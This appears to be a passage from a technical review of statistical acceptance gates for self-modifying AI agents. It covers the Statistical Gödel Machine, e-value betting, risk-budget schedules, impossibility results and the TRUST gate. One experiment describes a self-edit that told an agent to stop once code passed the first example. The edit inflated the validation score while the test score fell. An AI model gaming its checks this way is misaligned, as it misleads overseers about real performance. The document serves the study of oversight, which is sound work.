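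Tian and Ramdas's stronger method, ADDIS-Spending, uses each test's p-value, which is the probability that a candidate no better than the incumbent would produce evidence at least as favourable. The method moves to the next, smaller share only after a p-value in a middle range, so clear successes and clear failures don't reduce later thresholds. But it also multiplies every threshold by the width of that range. With a range from 0.25 to 0.5 and the k(k + 1) schedule, the first threshold drops from 0.025 to 0.00625. If only two of the first ten p-values fall within the range, however, the eleventh threshold is 0.00104, compared with 0.00038 under the schedule alone.

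This gain requires the p-values of bad candidates to behave like fresh random draws given all earlier results. Yao and colleagues warn that treatments sharing one control group may violate this condition. A gate that reuses test examples could violate it in the same way. The plain schedules are safer here because their guarantee holds for any dependence between p-values, as *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes.

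### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine combines a spending schedule with a fixed procedure for testing each candidate. Wu and colleagues give it this name because it replaces the proof that a Gödel machine demands with statistical evidence. In the revised version it works as follows:

1. The proposer develops a candidate and may screen it on development data. Screening uses none of the risk budget.
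2. If the candidate looks promising, the system freezes it, along with the incumbent, the measure of performance and the test.
3. The gate reserves δₖ from the risk budget, where k counts the confirmation tests begun so far.
4. The system runs both versions on fresh examples and records the difference on each.
5. If the evidence meets the threshold set by δₖ, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays, and the gate doesn't refund δₖ.

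The candidate and δₖ must be fixed before the confirmation data are examined. If the proposer could adjust the candidate after seeing those data, the candidate might fit their quirks. If δₖ were chosen after the result was known, it could always be set to a value at which the candidate passes.

Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of versions that the system adopts. The probability that the system ever accepts a candidate that is no better than its incumbent is at most the risk budget B if two conditions hold. First, given everything known just before confirmation k, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a δₖ chance of acceptance. Second, the reserved rates δₖ add up to at most B, however the run unfolds.

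The proof starts from the fact that freezing both versions fixes whether the candidate is better, even though the answer is still unknown. In every history that leads to a bad candidate at confirmation k, the chance of accepting it is at most δₖ, so the overall probability of a bad acceptance at k is at most the average of δₖ over all possible histories. Adding these averages over every k gives the average of δ₁ + δ₂ + …, which is at most B because the sum never exceeds B. By the union bound, the probability of ever accepting a bad candidate is therefore at most B.

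The theorem holds regardless of how the proposer works. A proposer that searched past test results for weaknesses would gain nothing as long as the next confirmation used fresh evidence.

If the measure of performance stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − B every accepted change is a real improvement, so the system's true score never falls. Cai and colleagues obtain a stronger result for a finite run by requiring evidence that each change gains at least γ. With the same probability, the total gain is then at least γ times the number of accepted changes. This also limits how many changes can be accepted when the score has a maximum. For example, if an agent starts at 0.60 on a scale that ends at 1 and γ is 0.02, it can accept at most 20 changes.

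Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting any bad change, not just the share of accepted changes that are bad, because an accepted change persists and later versions build on it. Their contribution is a protocol that applies existing statistical methods to a system that changes itself. They credit earlier work on repeated approval of models and repeated updates of decision policies, and in their simulations a standard spending procedure with the same schedule gave exactly the same results as theirs.

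### Evidence as a bet against "no improvement"

The theorem works with any test that keeps its false acceptance rate below δₖ. One option in the Statistical Gödel Machine is an e-value, which measures evidence as winnings from a bet. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes this as a game in which no strategy can reliably make money if the claim under test is true, so the more a player makes, the stronger the evidence against the claim.

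Here the claim is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The player starts with one unit of play money and bets a fraction of the current total, say 20%, on the candidate in each paired comparison. Suppose there are no ties. The money is multiplied by 1.2 if the candidate wins and by 0.8 if the incumbent wins. If the two are equally good, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the player expects to break even. If the candidate wins only 45% of comparisons, the average factor is 0.98, and the player expects to lose money.

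The gate accepts the candidate if the money ever reaches 1/δₖ. By Ville's inequality, a candidate that is no better has at most a δₖ chance of getting there, however long the game lasts. If the player stops as soon as the money reaches 1/δₖ, or after n comparisons if it hasn't, the expected amount at that point is at most 1, because the game is never favourable. The amount can't be negative, and it is at least 1/δₖ whenever the player reached the target. The expected amount is therefore at least 1/δₖ times the probability of reaching the target, so that probability is at most δₖ. This holds for every n, and so for an endless game.

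With a risk budget of 0.05 and the k(k + 1) schedule, the target is 40 for the first confirmation and 120 for the second. After 32 comparisons, the first candidate needs 27 wins and the second needs 30. For the first, 27 wins and 5 losses turn one unit into 1.2²⁷ × 0.8⁵, or about 45.

Ville's inequality covers repeated looks at the evidence for one candidate, whereas the spending schedule covers repeated tests of different candidates. With Ville's inequality, the gate can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or collect more if it falls just short. An ordinary test with a fixed sample size doesn't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a "significant" result by chance. Such checking is common; *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which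 56% admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

The player must fix each stake before seeing the outcome but may base it on earlier outcomes. The size of the stake affects how quickly the money grows if the candidate is better. Staking everything is risky because one complete loss permanently reduces the money to zero. The player can also divide the starting unit among several strategies and add up their winnings. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains that such a mixture keeps the guarantee.

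The test of each candidate must start with its own unit of money. In the first version of *SGM*, the money carried over from one candidate to the next, and the gate accepted any candidate that left the total above 1/B, where B is the budget. A bad candidate could therefore pass because of winnings from earlier good ones. With a budget of 0.1 the threshold is 10, so if an excellent candidate raised the total to 100, the next could lose half of it and still pass. The claim that the game is never favourable holds only while every candidate so far has been no better than its incumbent, so the first version's theorem on e-values fails when good and bad candidates are mixed. The revised version starts each test from one unit.

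The actual false acceptance rate is often well below δₖ. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) breaks down the difference. One part is the money the player expects to lose when the candidate is strictly worse. Another is the money still in play in games that end before reaching the target, which is large when the gate stops testing early.

### Two simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the protocol on a system that calculates integrals numerically by dividing the range of integration into intervals. The only adjustable setting was the number of intervals, which had seven options. Each proposal moved this setting one or two steps up or down. Performance was the share of 36 integrals that the system calculated to within 0.001. Because the researchers knew the exact answers, they could tell which accepted changes were bad.

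In simulations of 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds each, a gate that relied on screening alone made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of trajectories. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Zero errors in 2,000 trajectories is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.15% per trajectory.

However, a gate that required confirmation on new data at a constant 5% threshold, with no lifetime budget, also made no errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence for confirming candidates on new data, but no evidence that dividing a budget among the confirmations helped.

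A second simulation did show a difference between the constant threshold and the divided budget. In one setting, each round's candidate had a 25% chance of a large gain, 20% of a small gain, 30% of no effect and 25% of being worse. With a constant 5% threshold, 3.95% of trajectories included a false acceptance, compared with 0.15% under the divided budget. The divided budget also required about 20% more comparisons and accepted about 6% fewer real improvements. Nearly all the false acceptances involved changes with no effect. Only 0.05% of the trajectories with the constant threshold (one in 2,000) included a harmful change.

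Even the constant threshold stayed below 5% over the 40 rounds, at 3.95%, for two reasons. Screening stopped most candidates that had no effect, so only about four per trajectory reached confirmation. The test then checked the evidence only three times and stopped after 512 comparisons, so by the binomial distribution it accepted only about 1% of those candidates. But the mix of candidates in this setting is the same in every round, so over 400 rounds the 3.95% would grow to 1 − 0.9605¹⁰, or about 33%. The divided budget would keep the figure below 5% for any number of rounds.

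### Evidence from trained models

The first version of *SGM* reported several certified improvements in real learning systems, but the 2026 revision withdraws support for a number of them. One was a gain of 2.35 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, measured over 25 pairs of training runs. The revision gives a lower bound of about −80 points for this gain, so the evidence didn't certify any improvement. Another was a large gain in a simulated lunar-landing task, for which the revision finds lower bounds below zero at every sample size up to the full 19 pairs.

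Wu and colleagues also downgrade a 40-round learning run to exploratory evidence. They calculated lower bounds on its reported average gain of 0.606, on a scale from −1 to 1, under several assumptions about the sample size and the schedule, and every bound was negative. The samples were too small for the paper's bounds to establish a gain. The gains may still be real, and these results don't show that the changes were harmful.

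The image-classifier run described earlier is therefore the main evidence from a trained model. It used ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, with a risk budget of 0.05 and the k(k + 1) schedule. Its two confirmations together used two-thirds of the budget.

Since the researchers had set a limit of two confirmations in advance, they could have split the risk budget into equal shares of 2.5%. Online fallback would have raised the second threshold from 0.83% to 3.3%. Neither method would have changed the outcome, because a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would do at least as well as the rejected one about 57% of the time, far above either threshold.

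Both confirmations drew their images from the same pool. This meets the requirement for fresh evidence because the claim concerns the candidate's average performance on that pool, and even a proposer that knew every image in it couldn't predict which ones the next random draw would pick. Drawing the same image twice is therefore harmless, as is storing the model's answer to save time, but counting the earlier sample again without a new draw would break the requirement. However, a candidate that had memorised the pool's images could legitimately pass without being any better at recognising others.

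## When a finite risk budget makes improvement stop

A strict threshold rejects some good candidates as well as bad ones. If a schedule has a finite total, its thresholds shrink towards zero, and a gate with the same amount of evidence for every decision accepts good candidates less and less often. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* uses the term "alpha-death" for the point at which the remaining error allowance is so small that decision-making has effectively ended (alpha is the statistical symbol for a permitted error rate). *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) explains that spending schedules are prone to alpha-death because their allowance never grows.

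Falling power doesn't by itself mean that improvement stops. If the power at decision n is 1/n, it falls to zero, yet it adds up to infinity. What matters is how fast it falls. The two conditions that Scrivens sets for safe self-improvement are therefore about sums (TPRₙ is the power at decision n):

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The single-author preprint proves that no gate of a certain kind can meet both conditions if its false acceptance rates shrink at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p greater than 1. Most common schedules, including 0.05/[k(k + 1)], shrink this fast.

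### How the false acceptance rate limits power

Suppose the gate reduces everything it knows about a candidate to one score. Unsafe candidates' scores follow a bell curve (Gaussian) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Safe candidates' scores follow the same curve shifted up by Δ, which Scrivens calls the separation. With a separation of 1, a gate that accepts every score above 1 accepts half of the safe candidates and 16% of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold to 2.33 cuts the false acceptance rate to 1%, but it also lowers the power (the share of safe candidates accepted) to 9.2%. At a false acceptance rate of one in a million, the power is 0.0087%.

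The general proof doesn't require the measurements to be normally distributed. It assumes that any set of measurements a safe candidate might produce could also come from an unsafe one. A gate with a false acceptance rate of exactly zero then has no power, meaning that it never accepts a safe candidate either.

Let L(x) be the likelihood ratio of a measurement x, meaning how many times likelier x is to come from a safe candidate than from an unsafe one. Let P⁻ be the distribution of measurements for unsafe candidates, and let A be the set of measurements that the gate accepts. The false acceptance rate δ is the probability of A under P⁻, and the power is the integral of L over A:

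TPR = ∫ₐ L dP⁻, taken over x in A.

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals of products, splits this into two factors. For any number a greater than 1,

TPR ≤ C × δᵇ, where b = 1 − 1/a and C = (∫ Lᵃ dP⁻)^(1/a).

The constant C depends on how much the two distributions overlap but not on the gate. With δₙ = c/nᵖ, the power at decision n is therefore at most a constant divided by nᵖᵇ. The sum of these bounds is finite if pb > 1, which holds whenever a > p/(p − 1). If C is finite for some such a, the total power is finite.

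For bell curves with a separation of 1, choosing a = 3 gives C = 2.72 and b = 2/3. Under the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the bound then limits total power over an endless deployment to about 1.1. The best possible gate reaches only about 0.6. Total power is the expected number of good acceptances when every candidate is good, so even with a perfect proposer, this gate would accept fewer than one change on average over the whole deployment.

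The proof covers gates that adapt to past results and gates that combine several classifiers, because each still accepts some set of measurements at each decision. Scrivens says the inequality is standard and claims as new only its application to a sequence of self-modifications. For bell curves, Tian and Ramdas had already proved in 2019 that a schedule proportional to 1/nᵖ yields a finite expected number of correct acceptances.

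Overlap depends on what the gate measures. In Scrivens's model, each full set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so there would be no overlap for a gate that could determine safety from the full weights. The theorem applies to gates that first reduce the weights to a few features, because a safe set and an unsafe set can have the same features. It doesn't apply if the proposer can only make changes from a range already shown to be safe.

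### The ceiling for a known horizon

An operator who knows the horizon can do better than a shrinking schedule. Scrivens works out exactly how much better. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, the most powerful gate at any given false acceptance rate is the one that accepts the candidates with the highest likelihood ratios. Let T(δ) be its power. If a gate chose at random between two false acceptance rates, its power would be the average of the two powers, so the best gate at the average rate must have at least that much. Equal shares are therefore optimal, and the total power over N decisions with a risk budget B is at most

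N × T(B/N).

For bell curves, T(δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The formula assumes that the overlap is the same at every decision. Scrivens's figures are for a separation of 1 and a budget of 1. As the previous section showed, a budget of 1 can leave a bad acceptance more likely than not. The table adds the same calculation for a budget of 0.05 and for a much smaller separation.

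| Decisions | Separation 1, budget 1 | Separation 1, budget 0.05 | Separation 0.09, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.24 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

The small separation comes from a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), which measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091 for controllers of three simulated robots: an arm, a swimmer and a runner. At 0.09, the gate hardly outperforms one that ignores its measurements and accepts each candidate with a probability of one in a million, for a total power of 1. With the same separation and a budget of 0.05, the total over a million decisions is about 0.08, so the gate would probably never accept anything.

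Scrivens contrasts the 87.2 with 500,000 for a "verifier", a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. The 500,000 is the product of a million decisions and an assumed constant power of one half, not a measurement. The companion paper's gate reaches that power by making the proposed changes small enough that about half of them fall within a verified distance of a safe version. The comparison therefore leaves out how much each accepted change achieves.

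The ceiling grows slowly but without limit. With a separation of 1 and a budget of 1, it reaches about 800 after a trillion decisions. (Scrivens's approximate formula has an extra factor in the denominator and gives about 9 for a million decisions instead of 87.2.) So a finite risk budget doesn't in itself cap the number of improvements. An operator who announces a longer horizon in advance can always expect more of them, though the extra ones become very rare.

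The companion paper also reports that 18 classifiers failed the two conditions when they judged changes to a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. This is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because most of the classifiers kept a roughly constant false acceptance rate, and any gate that does so automatically breaks the first condition. In a separate test on artificial data with a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 18.5% of unsafe candidates and 86.4% of safe ones. Scrivens counts this classifier as a failure too, although the theoretical maximum power at that false acceptance rate is 86.5%. A test of the trade-off would need to lower the threshold over time and record how the power falls.

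### A schedule that meets both conditions

Some schedules, such as δₙ = c/(n ln² n) starting at n = 2, have a finite total but shrink more slowly than any c/nᵖ with p above 1. Scrivens concedes that the impossibility proof doesn't cover this schedule and that the best gate "can in principle" meet both conditions, which it does for bell curves.

The false acceptance rates have a finite sum because the integral of 1/(n ln² n) from 2 to infinity is 1/ln 2. It remains to show that the power has an infinite one. For bell curves, the likelihood ratio of a score y is e^(Δy − Δ²/2), which rises with y. If the gate accepts scores above z, every accepted score has a likelihood ratio of at least e^(Δz − Δ²/2). The power is the integral of this ratio over the accepted scores, so

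TPR ≥ δ × e^(Δz − Δ²/2).

As δ shrinks, the threshold z grows roughly like √(2 ln(1/δ)). Under this schedule, z is at least √(ln n) once n is large, so the power at decision n is at least a constant times

e^(Δ√(ln n)) / (n ln² n).

For any positive separation Δ, e^(Δ√(ln n)) eventually overtakes ln² n, because an exponential in √(ln n) outgrows any polynomial in √(ln n). From then on, the statistical power is at least a constant times 1/n, and the sum of 1/n is infinite.

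In practice the gain is slight. With a separation of 1 and a total budget of 0.05, the slow schedule gives a total power of about 1.0 over the first million decisions, compared with about 0.6 for the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)] over an endless run. Making the deployment ten times longer adds little more than 0.1. An operator who knew in advance that there would be a million decisions could have achieved a total power of 7.6.

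Tian and Ramdas recommend slow schedules of this kind when nothing is known about the candidates or the horizon. They add that a schedule can be too slow for a run that ends early, because it reserves allowance for decisions that are never made. They prove that among schedules proportional to 1/nᵖ, the best p for a run of N decisions falls towards 1 as N grows.

### When every schedule fails

Wu and colleagues prove a related result that allows no exception for slow schedules, but it needs a stronger assumption about the evidence. Suppose that each decision uses new evidence, and compare two distributions for it: the actual one, and a reference distribution for a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. Two things must hold at every decision, whatever has happened before:

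- If the evidence came from the reference distribution, the gate would accept with probability at most δₖ.
- No possible set of results is more than C times as likely under the actual distribution as under the reference one, where C is the same for all decisions.

The actual probability of acceptance is the sum, over all results that lead to acceptance, of their actual probabilities. Each of these is at most C times the reference probability, and the reference probabilities add up to at most δₖ. The gate therefore accepts with probability at most C × δₖ. Adding this up over all decisions gives

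expected number of acceptances ≤ C × (δ₁ + δ₂ + …) ≤ C × B.

The expected number of accepted candidates is finite, so the gate almost surely accepts only finitely many. This holds even if the decisions are not independent, and regardless of how large or small the available improvements are.

A gate that makes repeated comparisons, up to a fixed limit, satisfies the second requirement. Suppose each comparison yields a win or a loss, and the candidate's gain g is its share of wins minus its share of losses. The candidate is (1 + g)ⁿ times as likely to win n comparisons in a row as one with no gain, which has equal chances of winning and losing. When g is positive, no other result has a higher ratio. If the gate makes 20 comparisons per candidate and no gain exceeds 0.10, C is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. With a budget of 0.05, the expected number of acceptances is at most 0.34, so the gate has at most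 a 34% chance of ever accepting anything.

This gate must also stop at some point. A candidate no better than the incumbent has about a one-in-a-million (2⁻²⁰) chance of winning all 20 comparisons. Under the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the permitted rate falls below that at the 229th attempt. From then on, even a perfect score isn't enough evidence, so the gate can't accept any candidate unless it sometimes accepts at random.

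For larger samples, the theorem can't predict when a real gate would stop, as Wu and colleagues point out. With 512 comparisons and no limit on the gain, for example, C is 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. They present the result as a general fact about repeated testing and credit Feng, Emerson and Simon, who in 2021 described how the approval of updates to medical software loses power as the error allowance runs out.

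The two theorems differ on slow schedules because of how large the likelihood ratio can become. If it never exceeds C, power is at most C × δ, so a finite sum of false acceptance rates means a finite sum of power. For bell curves the likelihood ratio has no upper limit, because a high enough score can favour a safe candidate by any factor. The ratio of power to false acceptance rate therefore keeps rising as the gate gets stricter. With a separation of 1, it is 9.24 at a rate of 1%, 32.7 at 0.01%, and 87.2 at one in a million. These values match the ceilings for a budget of 1, since N × T(1/N) is the same ratio. On a slow schedule, this rise can be just enough to make the sum of power infinite while the sum of false acceptance rates stays finite. Hölder's inequality connects the two cases, since the exponent b approaches 1 as a increases and can equal 1 when the likelihood ratio is bounded.

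Wins and losses on a fixed number of test questions are closer to the limited case than to a bell curve, because the total score has a maximum. A bell curve approximates that score well near the middle, but the exception for slow schedules depends on the curve's far tail, which a fixed test can't reproduce.

### Power after forty attempts

Improvement can fade long before either theorem forces it to stop. Wu and colleagues calculated the power of their gate for a candidate with a gain of 0.10, which wins 55% of comparisons. The gate could make at most 512 comparisons and used a budget of 0.05 with the k(k + 1) schedule. They also calculated the highest power possible for any test with the same threshold and number of comparisons.

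| Confirmation attempt | Permitted error rate | Power of the test they used | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

At a constant threshold of 5%, the highest possible power would be 73% at every attempt. By the tenth attempt, the schedule alone has therefore cut this maximum by about four-fifths.

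The test was also inefficient. It bet 20% of its play money on each comparison, which is slightly too much when the gain is 0.10, so the average logarithm of the money falls even though the candidate is better. A mixture of six smaller and larger stakes, which Wu and colleagues had fixed in advance, did even worse, with a power of 1.7% at the tenth attempt. No choice of stakes could have raised the power at that attempt above 14.6%.

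Screening further lowers the chance of acceptance. The gate first makes four comparisons and continues only if the candidate wins at least three. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 passes this screen 39% of the time, which lowers its overall chance of acceptance at the tenth attempt to 1.8%.

In another setting of the 40-round simulations described earlier, where the largest available gain was 0.10, the gate accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per run, compared with 1.30 under a constant threshold of 5%. The total gain was about a quarter as large. The gate avoided about as many false acceptances as in the earlier setting, and nearly all of them were again changes with no effect. An operator who cares mainly about harmful changes would have given up most of the gain for little protection.

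### Earning back the allowance

One response to alpha-death is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. This is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any bad acceptance. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* describes methods for controlling this rate that regain part of their risk budget with every acceptance. One of them, LORD++, starts a new copy of its schedule for allocating that budget each time it accepts a candidate, so a steady supply of good candidates keeps the thresholds from shrinking to zero.

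If the limit allows 5% of accepted changes to be bad, a gate that has accepted 1,000 changes may have accepted about 50 bad ones. That can be reasonable for a scientist who collects findings and later discards the false ones. It is harder to justify for self-modifications, because they persist and the number of bad ones can grow without limit in an endless run.

The allowance can also build up over a long series of good acceptances, and the gate may then use it to accept a series of bad ones, which the paper calls "piggybacking". A long period without acceptances still drains the allowance. The paper's remedy is to give recent decisions more weight than old ones. The gate can then pause until its earlier decisions carry little weight and start again, but its guarantee mostly concerns the recent past. The standard proofs for these methods also require independent p-values, which candidates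 descended from one another may not provide.

### More evidence for each decision

A gate can keep the stronger guarantee if it collects more evidence as its thresholds tighten. Both impossibility results assume a limit on the evidence available for a single decision, and more testing raises that limit. With n comparisons and a gain of g, the separation between a real improvement and a change with no effect is about g√n. For a gain of 0.10, the separation is 2.3 after 512 comparisons and 4.5 after 2,048.

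Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of comparisons that is enough. Suppose each comparison gives a value between −1 and 1, and the candidate's true average gain is μ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n such values exceeds the true gain by more than √(2 ln(1/δₖ)/n) with probability at most δₖ. The gate accepts only if the measured average is above this amount, so it accepts a candidate with no gain with probability at most δₖ. The same inequality limits bad luck in the other direction: the measured average falls short of μ by more than √(2 ln(1/m)/n) with probability at most m. A good candidate therefore passes with probability at least 1 − m if μ is greater than the sum of the two margins, which means

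n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/δₖ) + √ln(1/m))².

With a gain of 0.05, a power of 90% (so m is 0.1), and the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the first attempt needs about 9,500 comparisons, the 1,000th about 25,200, and the 1,000,000th about 39,800. The millionth attempt needs only about four times as many comparisons as the first.

A gate that follows this rule meets both of Scrivens's conditions if good candidates keep offering a gain of at least 0.05. Its false acceptance rates add up to at most 0.05, and its power is at least 90% at every attempt, so its total power is infinite. This doesn't contradict either theorem, because the proofs don't allow the constant in Scrivens's inequality or the limit C on the likelihood ratio to grow, and here both grow with the sample. Scrivens concludes that gates for self-improving systems should rely on verification rather than classification, but a purely statistical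 gate can also meet the conditions when its evidence grows.

Whether an operator can gather enough evidence depends on how long each comparison takes. In the image-classifier run, a batch of 25,000 comparisons took 31 seconds on one graphics card, and training one branch took about 23 minutes. At that speed, even the millionth attempt would need less than a minute of testing. If each comparison were instead a software task that takes an agent an hour, each of the two versions would need about 39,800 hours of running time for the same attempt, or four and a half years if its tasks ran one after another.

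Scrivens argues that the amount of data needed grows much faster, roughly as n²ᵖ for a false acceptance rate of c/nᵖ, where n is the number of decisions. For p = 2, it would grow as n⁴. The argument concerns a different kind of gate, one that learns from labelled examples to predict whether a candidate is safe, without testing the candidate itself. The argument is also incomplete because it starts from an upper bound on a classifier's error, which shows how many examples are enough but not that fewer would fail.

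### Smaller gains and rarer failures

The number of comparisons grows slowly, from 9,500 to 39,800, only if gains stay the same size, which they can't do indefinitely on a score with a maximum. If the score runs from 0 to 1, the smallest of 100 successive improvements is at most 0.01, and the smallest of 1,000 is at most 0.001. By the formula above, a gain of 0.01 at the 100th attempt requires about 500,000 comparisons, and a gain of 0.001 at the 1,000th requires about 63 million.

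If each gain is half the one before, the evidence runs out sooner. Starting from 0.05, the tenth gain is about 0.0001, and detecting it at the tenth attempt takes nearly 4 billion comparisons. The smaller gain causes almost all of this increase, while the tighter threshold accounts for a factor of only about 1.6.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how often the two versions perform equally well. In the second round of the image-classifier run, their results differed on only 806 of 25,000 images. A statistical test that used this fact might need about a thirtieth as many comparisons. Developers can also move to a harder benchmark, where further progress produces a larger measured gain, but a certificate from the new benchmark does not cover performance on the old one.

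Rare catastrophes are a worse problem. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses, because it concerns the average score. Suppose a change raises that score by 0.05 but gives the system a one-in-a-million chance of disaster on each task. The disaster has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 39,800 test tasks.

A gate could test for disasters directly and accept only candidates that complete n tasks without one. If a candidate's chance of disaster is at least q per task, it passes with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. Keeping this probability below δₖ takes about ln(1/δₖ)/q tasks. With q at one in a million and the same schedule as before, the gate needs 3.7 million tasks at the first attempt and 31 million at the millionth. The tightening threshold again adds little, and most of the testing is needed because the disaster is so rare.

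But a fixed q isn't enough for a long deployment. Suppose each accepted version carries out 1,000 tasks before the next decision. If every version has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per task, the expected number of disasters after 1,000 versions is 1, even if the gate has made no errors. To keep the total risk from use below 5% over an unlimited run, the tolerated chance of disaster per task must shrink over successive versions, for example as qₖ = 0.05/[1,000 × k(k + 1)]. To justify use on 1,000 tasks, the first version then needs about 150,000 test tasks without a disaster, and the 1,000th needs about 340 billion.

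## Small tolerated losses that add up

A gate that must almost never accept a bad change needs a lot of evidence, often more than the operator can collect. Designers relax this requirement by allowing some bad acceptances, as long as these remain a small share of the total, or by no longer counting small losses as bad. Either way, real improvements pass more easily, but losses can build up over a long deployment.

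### Three promises about bad acceptances

A designer can promise to limit the chance of accepting any bad change during the whole run (the family-wise error rate), the chance of accepting each bad candidate, or the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. Suppose each limit is 5%, half of all candidates are bad, and the gate accepts half of the good ones. The table shows roughly how many bad acceptances each promise then allows on average, assuming the designer uses a risk budget to keep the family-wise promise.

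| Decisions | Limit on any bad acceptance | Limit per test | Limit on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 250 | 132 |

A 5% limit on the share of accepted modifications that are bad (the false discovery rate described earlier) allows one bad acceptance for every 19 good ones, so the number of bad acceptances can grow indefinitely in an endless run. Limiting the chance of a wrong acceptance in each test doesn't cap that number either, and it doesn't control the share, which also depends on the mix of good and bad candidates.

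An operator can tolerate a limited share of bad changes if the good changes more than make up for them. The score rises on average if (1 − s)g is greater than sL, where s is the share of bad changes, g is the average gain from a good change and L is the average loss from a bad one. If 5% of changes are bad, the average loss can be up to 19 times the average gain. At 30%, it can be only about 2.3 times the average gain. This calculation applies only if gains can compensate for losses. If one bad change could disable a safeguard or leak private data, the operator needs the family-wise promise.

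The promise also concerns an average over possible runs. Suppose 97% of runs accept ten good changes each, and the other 3% accept 1,000 bad changes each. The expected share of bad changes in a run is 3%, but about three-quarters of all changes accepted across the runs are bad.

### How TRUST limits the share

Gao and colleagues limit this share with a gate called TRUST (Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing). They define the false evolution rate as

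FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of changes accepted in a run and F is the number of those that lower the true score by at least ε. A run that accepts nothing counts as zero. The tolerance ε is a non-inferiority margin, a term from drug trials that test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one.

TRUST starts with a budget q for the false evolution rate and, by default, spends an equal part of it in each of T rounds. If the gate has already accepted R changes, the permitted false acceptance rate for the next candidate is

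α = (q/T) × (R + 1),

up to a fixed cap. With q = 0.30 and 30 rounds, this rate is 1% before any acceptance, 2% after one and 5% after four. Acceptances don't refill the budget, but they make the same spending buy a looser threshold.

This is safe because each bad change makes up a smaller share of the accepted changes when the gate accepts more of them. If the gate accepts a bad change after accepting R others, the final total is at least R + 1, so the bad change makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of it. The gate accepts a bad change with probability at most α, so that change adds at most α/(R + 1), or q/T, to the expected share of bad changes. Over T rounds, these contributions add up to at most q. The proof assumes that TRUST corrects sufficiently for reusing validation examples.

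A language model can adjust how much of the budget each round uses, based on the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds, but it must do so before that round's test begins. Poor choices can waste the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee.

The margin makes improvements easier to confirm. Without one, a real improvement can be so small that no fixed number of examples will distinguish it from a change with no effect, but with one the gate only has to distinguish it from a loss of at least ε. Gao and colleagues prove that with enough data TRUST accepts nearly every improvement, and their proof requires a positive margin. However, accepting a change that loses slightly less than ε never counts as an error, no matter how often it happens. Their lower bound on the final gain subtracts these tolerated losses separately.

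### TRUST compared with other gates

Gao and colleagues experimented with agents that edited their own harness. They used three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; DROP, which tests reasoning about passages of text; and APPS, a set of programming problems. They ran each gate on each benchmark with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, for 30 rounds with five random seeds. Each round tested one candidate on up to 40 examples from a pool of 200, and the researchers measured the results on a separate set of 300 examples.

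The table shows averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. PACE is ZayxShawn's gate, and the two SGM gates are versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine with different statistical bounds.

| Gate | Promise | Mean gain (points) | Accepted changes that brought no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 23.6 | 45.59% |
| PACE | At most 5% per test | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM, Hoeffding | At most 50% for any bad acceptance | 2.8 | 0% |
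| SGM, Bernstein | At most 50% for any bad acceptance | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | Share of at most 30%, margin of 10 points | 24.84 | 2.78% |

TRUST's main advantage over the greedy gate was stability. The largest fall from an earlier score averaged 0.05 points under TRUST and 5.0 under the greedy gate. In one APPS run, the greedy gate accepted an instruction to stop once a program appeared to pass the first example in the problem. The score on the 40 validation problems rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, but the test score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. The difference in final gain was small, however, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations.

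The 2.78% figure is imprecise. The reported standard errors imply that only two of TRUST's 30 runs accepted any changes that brought no gain. Such changes made up half of those accepted in one run and a third in the other.

The SGM gates accepted only three changes in all their runs, mainly because the tests were so small. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the incumbent never beats the candidate on any example. In the first round, the candidate then needs the following number of wins out of 40:

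| Gate | Wins needed |
|---|---|
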